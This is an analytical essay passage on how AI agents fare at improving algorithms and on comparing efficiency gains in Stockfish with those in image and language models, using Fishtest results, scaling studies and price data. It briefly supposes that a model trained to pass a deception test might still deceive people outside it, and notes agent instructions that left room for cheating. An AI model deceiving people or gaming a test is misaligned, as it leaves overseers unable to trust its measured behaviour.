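AI agents can struggle to improve algorithms even when a program can score their results. In *AI4AI-Bench*, a benchmark described by Vaughan (2026), coding agents have four hours on a graphics processor to improve the training algorithm in one of ten research projects. They succeed sometimes but not reliably. On NanoGPT-Bench, which is based on a months-long research task, agents mostly adjusted numerical settings and recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made, according to a summary on Backlist. These agents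 could measure their results, so they were presumably short of good ideas or of the time and compute to test them.

Judging research without running it looks harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between the two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, 60% is just under two standard errors above guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

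*TasteVal* gave its model experimental results as it worked, while *TASTE* gave its models only written proposals, so the two may not measure the same ability. The difference suggests that AI may speed up research with quick feedback much more than decisions about which problems are worth solving. If so, progress in chess would be a reasonable guide to some of an AI company's work but a poor guide to the rest.

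### When the score is only a proxy

Researchers who can't measure what they want often measure something related. Suppose a change's measured gain M is the sum of its real gain G and an effect Q that appears only on the test. If G and Q vary independently around zero and follow normal distributions, the real gain to expect from a change with measured gain M is

M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Q))

where Var means variance. If G and Q vary equally, half of the measured gain is an illusion. When Q is random error, more measurements reduce it. When Q comes from a difference between the test and the real goal, repeating the test gives a more precise value for the wrong quantity. A model trained to do well on a test for deception, for example, might still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover.

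Chess largely avoids this because engines are meant to win games and Fishtest measures whether they do. The measure is imperfect, though. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke noted that the most respected competitions use games of between 3 and 90 minutes, far longer than most test games. Changes can also suit the openings Fishtest uses, and the *Fishtest faq* warns that they may do less well with others.

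People also use Stockfish for purposes other than winning. On 24 August 2025, the project accepted a simplification that had passed tests of 136,160 short games and 80,022 long ones (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250824-1758*, 2025). Six days later, a developer reversed it because it had made Stockfish worse at finding forced checkmates (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250830-1306*, 2025). The match results had not revealed the problem because an engine can miss the quickest mate and still win. The simplification returned on 6 September, after another change had removed the side effect. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250906-0555* (2025) mentions a check on 6,554 positions. The developers could fix the problem within two weeks because someone had a second test that measured mate-finding directly, but nobody has such a test for many of the things people want from AI.

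### AI agents on chess engines

If research is easier to automate when experiments need few resources and give exact results, AI agents should do well at improving Stockfish. Jost Triller tried using them for this in 2025 and described the results in the TalkChess thread *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* Language models proposed and wrote patches, and scripts tested them on a system other than Fishtest. Triller then submitted the successful patches to Fishtest by hand.

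Of roughly 500 patches, three had passed Fishtest's short test by 21 July. In August one also passed the long test, with 82,891 wins and 81,995 losses in 321,012 games, a gain of about one Elo point. The long test took nearly two years of processor time. A useless patch has about a 1% chance of passing it, so the improvement was probably real. Triller called the process trial and error, but said people work the same way "just with a better success ratio".

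One success in 500 is a much lower rate than Karpathy's 20 in 700, but Stockfish was harder to improve. Matovic suspected that its code was among the most heavily optimised anywhere, and it had already been through 12 years of Fishtest. The experiment shows that easy testing didn't make 2025 models productive at the frontier of chess programming, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

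Agents have done better at building engines from scratch. In a 2026 experiment reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Claude Code and Codex produced playable engines even in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Sable, a 2026 engine whose code Claude wrote, plays at about 3,200 on the CCRL scale, several hundred points below Stockfish. Clauday's newsletter *Loop Daily* (2026) reports that an agent raised another engine's rating to 2,718 in 70 experiments. It compares that engine with the world's top 50 players, although engine and human ratings come from different pools. Programmers have published the methods behind strong engines for decades, so these projects show that agents can combine known techniques.

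In *Sable 1.6*, forum member op12no2 asks one model after another to beat the best engine the previous ones have produced. The instructions leave room for cheating, but the models had behaved well so far. Claude Opus 4.8 ran its own sequential probability ratio test, while Grok 4.3 didn't use the testing tools. Op12no2 described the results as "nothing remarkable yet".

A larger version of Triller's experiment would soon need a lot of computing. Testing a patch that has no effect takes about 160,000 short games on average, or 55 days on one core. Testing 10,000 such patches would take around 1,500 years of processor time, about 7% of everything Fishtest has used since 2013. Agents that produced ideas much faster than people would therefore have to choose carefully which ones to test, even in chess, where a single game takes half a minute.

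## How chess compares with efficiency gains in neural networks

The 32-fold gain that hippke measured between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is in the compute an engine uses to choose a move. The 44-fold gain in image recognition is in the compute needed to train a network once, before anyone uses it, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, and engines did nearly all of their calculating during the game. Since 2017, neural networks have moved much of that calculation into training.

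### How calculation moved into training

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone. For each position, its network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to find a better move than the network would choose alone. The program plays games against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for further training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes this loop as taking a network from random play to superhuman play without human input.

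The training loop needs a lot of computing before the engine plays its first serious game. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for about nine hours to generate AlphaZero's chess training games, but only four for its matches. Those four chips would have needed about 15 months to generate the same training games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method, gets its training games from volunteers' computers.

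Stockfish took a smaller step in the same direction when it adopted NNUE in 2020. The developers had the engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained a small network to predict the resulting scores. During a game, the network quickly approximates the score such a search would give, so part of the searching has already been done once, on other computers.

Stockfish 13 has a neural network, which Stockfish 3 lacks. The match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* counted only thinking time, not the compute used to train the network. Some of the 32-fold gain therefore came from this extra training compute, which is why Christiano preferred to test versions without networks.

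Estimates of training efficiency in AI, such as Hernandez and Brown's, include the compute used for the final training run but not for the experiments that led to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other 90% corresponds to the compute used for games on Fishtest, which matches between two versions of Stockfish also leave out.

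Training figures for language models can also leave out some of the compute involved, much as they can for NNUE. In a technique called distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

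Moving the work into training doesn't help on every computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* found Leela less efficient than Stockfish 8 on slow processors. Leela's large network does far more arithmetic per position, which suits graphics processors much better than an old PC, and some networks wouldn't run on an old PC at all.

The best network size also depends on whether the aim is to save compute in training or in play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied AlphaZero-style players on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If its results also held for chess and Go, AlphaZero could have reached a higher rating with the same training time by using a network up to 100 times larger. But a larger network takes longer to choose each move, so a smaller one can still be the better choice in timed games.

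### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones measured how much less search a program needs if it trains for longer. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved copies of the networks as they improved and had the copies play each other. In the range where more training still helped, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling.

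Jones then varied how many nodes the programs searched when choosing a move on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512. At a fixed strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. This surprised Jones, who had expected extra compute to help much more during play than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

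This saving would appear in a chess-style match as a 15-fold gain from software, although nobody had improved the algorithm. At the same rate, an eightfold increase in training compute, which matches the speed-up of processors between 2013 and 2021, would cut the search needed by a factor of about 11. The rate for Hex may not apply to Stockfish, which combines a small network with a very large search, but it shows how large a gain in compute per move could come from training alone.

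Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how much people use the program. Let T be the original training compute and P the total compute its users need for choosing moves. Training ten times as much adds 9T and removes 14/15 of P, so it saves compute only if P is more than about 9.6 times T. A free engine running on a huge number of computers may easily pass that point, but a network built for a single match would not.

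### Measured rates in vision and language

Stockfish's 32-fold gain means the compute it needed for a given strength halved about every 19 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

Hernandez and Brown found only slightly faster progress in image recognition, with the compute needed to match AlexNet halving every 16 months. They measured this by training open-source versions of well-known image classifiers. The best needed 1/22 as many passes through the training images as AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

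The 44-fold gain is sensitive to details of the training. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Changing how quickly the learning rate fell during training often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of training the networks again. They fitted a statistical model in which a classifier's accuracy depends on its data and its effective compute. The part for effective compute is

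constant + a × (year − 2012) + b × ln(compute)

The parameter *a* measures how much classifiers improve each year with the same compute, and *b* measures how much they gain from more compute. The compute required for the same performance therefore halves every ln 2 × *b*/*a* years. The estimates of 0.159 for *a* and 0.154 for *b* give a halving time of about eight months. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

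They also showed that the rate depends heavily on the target accuracy. In their model, the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Early networks might need almost unlimited compute to reach the accuracy of recent ones. The choice of target has the same effect in chess.

For language models, the standard early estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of several hundred models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they found a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving every eight months. Epoch AI now gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times for the yearly gain. The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute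 also have the best methods, it is hard to separate their effects, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

More recent estimates of efficiency gains are mostly higher and no more certain. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed them for Epoch AI and found that the central estimates in 2025 studies ranged from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. His own best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. His estimate covers all training, including the stage after the main run in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

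The data are so sparse that estimates of efficiency gains can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

Ho was also suspicious of his own number. At 10 times a year, software would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two language models' designs are not very different. He thinks most of the gain came from better training data, so he avoids the term "algorithmic progress".

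Cunningham and colleagues use a narrower measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did in 2019. That time had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, equivalent to halving every nine months.

| Estimate | What improved | Period | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hippke's Stockfish match | Compute per move | 2013–2021 | 19 months | 1.5× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× |
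| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training of image classifiers | From 2012 | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training of language models | 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training to GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training of language models | Recent years | 4 months | 10× |

By every central estimate, efficiency has improved faster in neural networks than in chess. The difference is small for AlexNet, but Ho's best guess implies about five times as many doublings per year as in chess.

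### Why the gain depends on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. Its researchers took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for other inventions, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

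Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of designs at several sizes. Before 2017, the usual design for language models was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer then replaced it and is the basis of today's models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens when a new design improves faster with compute than the old one. The prediction error of a language model, above a minimum that no model can avoid, falls roughly as a power of compute, C^(−α). If the old and new designs have different exponents, the old design needs G times as much compute as the new one, where

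G = k × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

and k is a constant. With equal exponents, G is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 20% larger, using 100 times as much compute multiplies G by about 2.5.

The study estimates a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with the first Transformers, extrapolating to 2023 training budgets. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text, adds a factor of 3.7. All the improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold per year, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it when counted in doublings. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

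The same thing happens in chess, where Stockfish 17's advantage over Stockfish 14 rose from a factor of 6 to about 16 when thinking time increased sixfold. The study estimates that the gain over an LSTM in language models grows by 63% in a year when compute budgets grow about fourfold. At that rate, six times the compute would raise the gain by about 86%, compared with 167% in the Stockfish matches. The effect therefore looks at least as strong in chess, although the chess figure relies on only two measurements, one of them extrapolated.

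A measured rate of progress can be an artefact of the program chosen for comparison. If developers kept training the same kind of modern Transformer with ever more compute, its gain over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, but its gain over a plain Transformer would stay at a factor of two. Similarly, a tester who ran Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 on faster and faster computers would record steady software progress, even though neither program had changed. Christiano draws this distinction between better software and software adapted to bigger computers.

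The evidence for language models is weaker than it sounds. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Ho points out that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Chess players can measure scale dependence directly by giving two engines more time. Ho adds that language models kept improving in the year before he wrote, with little growth in training compute. Better data might explain that improvement, but scale dependence can't.

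### The cost of running a model

The compute needed to run a trained network is a closer match to compute per move. Hernandez and Brown looked at this briefly for image recognition. They found that the compute needed to classify an image as well as AlexNet fell 18-fold in five years, and the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, fell tenfold in three and a half years. These are halving times of 15 and 13 months, somewhat shorter than in chess.

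For language models, most of the evidence comes from prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on puzzles based on games such as chess, and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. In the paper's most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

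Better software is only one reason for the fall, since chips also became cheaper relative to their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. Dividing the yearly 13-fold fall by 1.5 leaves a fall of almost 9 times a year from other causes.

That remainder still includes profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. One reader added that AI companies have been selling at a loss, funded by investors. The remainder also includes savings from distillation, which moves the cost to training a larger model.

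*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It tries to remove the first two causes by looking only at open models, which many companies can host in competition with each other, and dividing out cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms, which seems the fairest number to compare with chess. It corresponds to a halving every eight months, about two and a half times Stockfish's rate of improvement.

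AI prices fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score drops 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Competition between sellers could produce this pattern, but chess engines show a similar one in compute, where prices play no role. Recent work on Stockfish has saved far less compute at Kasparov's level than at the top of the rating list.

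*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimates a far slower rate from the posted prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, the price of a token (a short piece of text) fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving each year. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Removing tests whose questions may have leaked into the training data left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, but it changed Zhu's rate by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the 0.73 estimate.

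Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write much more text before they answer. The price per token is therefore like the computation per node in chess, which can fall while an engine searches more nodes per move.

As AI models come to need less computing power to run, new abilities also reach ordinary computers much sooner than they did in chess. PC engines took nine years to match Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models.

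### A forecast from 2013

Suppose a forecaster in 2013 had read Grace's report and assumed that neural networks would improve at the same rate as chess engines. If hardware and software contribute equally to progress and computers double in speed every 18 months, software also doubles in efficiency every 18 months, close to the 19 months that hippke later measured. The table applies the 18-month doubling time to the periods for which researchers have since measured progress, although some of these periods begin in 2012.

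| Measure | Period | Gain at the chess rate | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 25× | 44× |
| Training of large language models | 2012–2023 | 160× | 3,360× or 22,000× |
| Training of very small language models | 2012–2023 | 160× | About 20× |
| Training to GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | 25× | 700× |

The forecast does well for image recognition, the most prominent part of the field in 2013, missing less than one of the five and a half doublings. It is much too slow for large language models, where it predicts between half and two thirds of the doublings. It is too fast for very small language models because they gained little from the Transformer.

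The forecaster might instead have used the ratio of software gains to hardware gains, and assumed that software would keep pace with hardware however fast hardware improved. The forecast then depends on what counts as hardware. If it means better chips, the forecast for image recognition between 2012 and 2019 is 11-fold, which is Hernandez and Brown's figure for the gain from Moore's law. The measured gain was 44-fold. Computing per dollar has since improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which would also be too low a forecast for language models.

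The forecast is very different if hardware means all the compute used in training. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies spent more. Across all her fields, Grace found software gains half to fully as large as hardware gains, which would imply software progress of 2.2- to 5-fold a year. That range includes most of the estimates for language models, but not Ho's best guess of 10-fold.

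But the same rule fails badly for the years before. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Even the low end of Grace's range implies that software should have become about 550 times as efficient, but Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain. Their measure probably understates progress because it uses AlexNet's modest accuracy as the target, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is more than 20-fold.

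The chess record also gave the forecaster no reason to expect such growth in compute. People who bought a new PC for chess every few years got a faster machine for roughly the same money. Deep Blue's budget was an exception, but IBM retired the machine after one famous match. In AI, training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, so most of the growth in compute came from larger budgets.

### Progress per unit of research effort

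Comparing progress per year is unfair to chess, because the effort behind AI grew much faster. The number of tests on Fishtest grew by about 23% a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

They combine the inputs to research by weighting the growth of each one by its share of spending:

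growth of effort = labour's share × growth of staff + compute's share × growth of compute

where the growth rates are logarithmic. If compute takes two thirds of the spending and staff grow 2.5-fold a year, research effort roughly triples every year. This is only a rough figure. Total staff includes salespeople, and the chips also serve customers.

With effort tripling each year, software progress of 3 times a year means that efficiency doubles once for each doubling of effort. At Ho's rate of 10 times a year, it would double 2.1 times. The same simple ratio for Stockfish is 2.4. AI software improved much faster per year than Stockfish, but its gain for each doubling of effort was no larger, and quite possibly much smaller.

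Image recognition falls in between. Hernandez and Brown report that total investment in AI companies grew fivefold between 2012 and 2018, or 2.3 doublings, while efficiency rose 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings. The ratio is 2.0, if investment in all kinds of AI is a fair measure of the work on image recognition.

As with Stockfish, these simple ratios may differ from the long-run returns to research effort. AI research is probably even further from a settled state than Stockfish was, because its budgets have grown quickly.

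A forecast therefore depends heavily on whether it uses Stockfish's fitted long-run returns of 0.83 or its simple ratio of 2.4. If effort triples every year, software efficiency would grow 2.5-fold a year with returns of 0.83 and 14-fold with a ratio of 2.4. The first growth rate matches the rate measured at GPT-2's level of performance, and the second is not far above Ho's best guess. Nobody could have made either forecast in 2013, when Fishtest had just started and few people expected research on neural networks to triple in a year.
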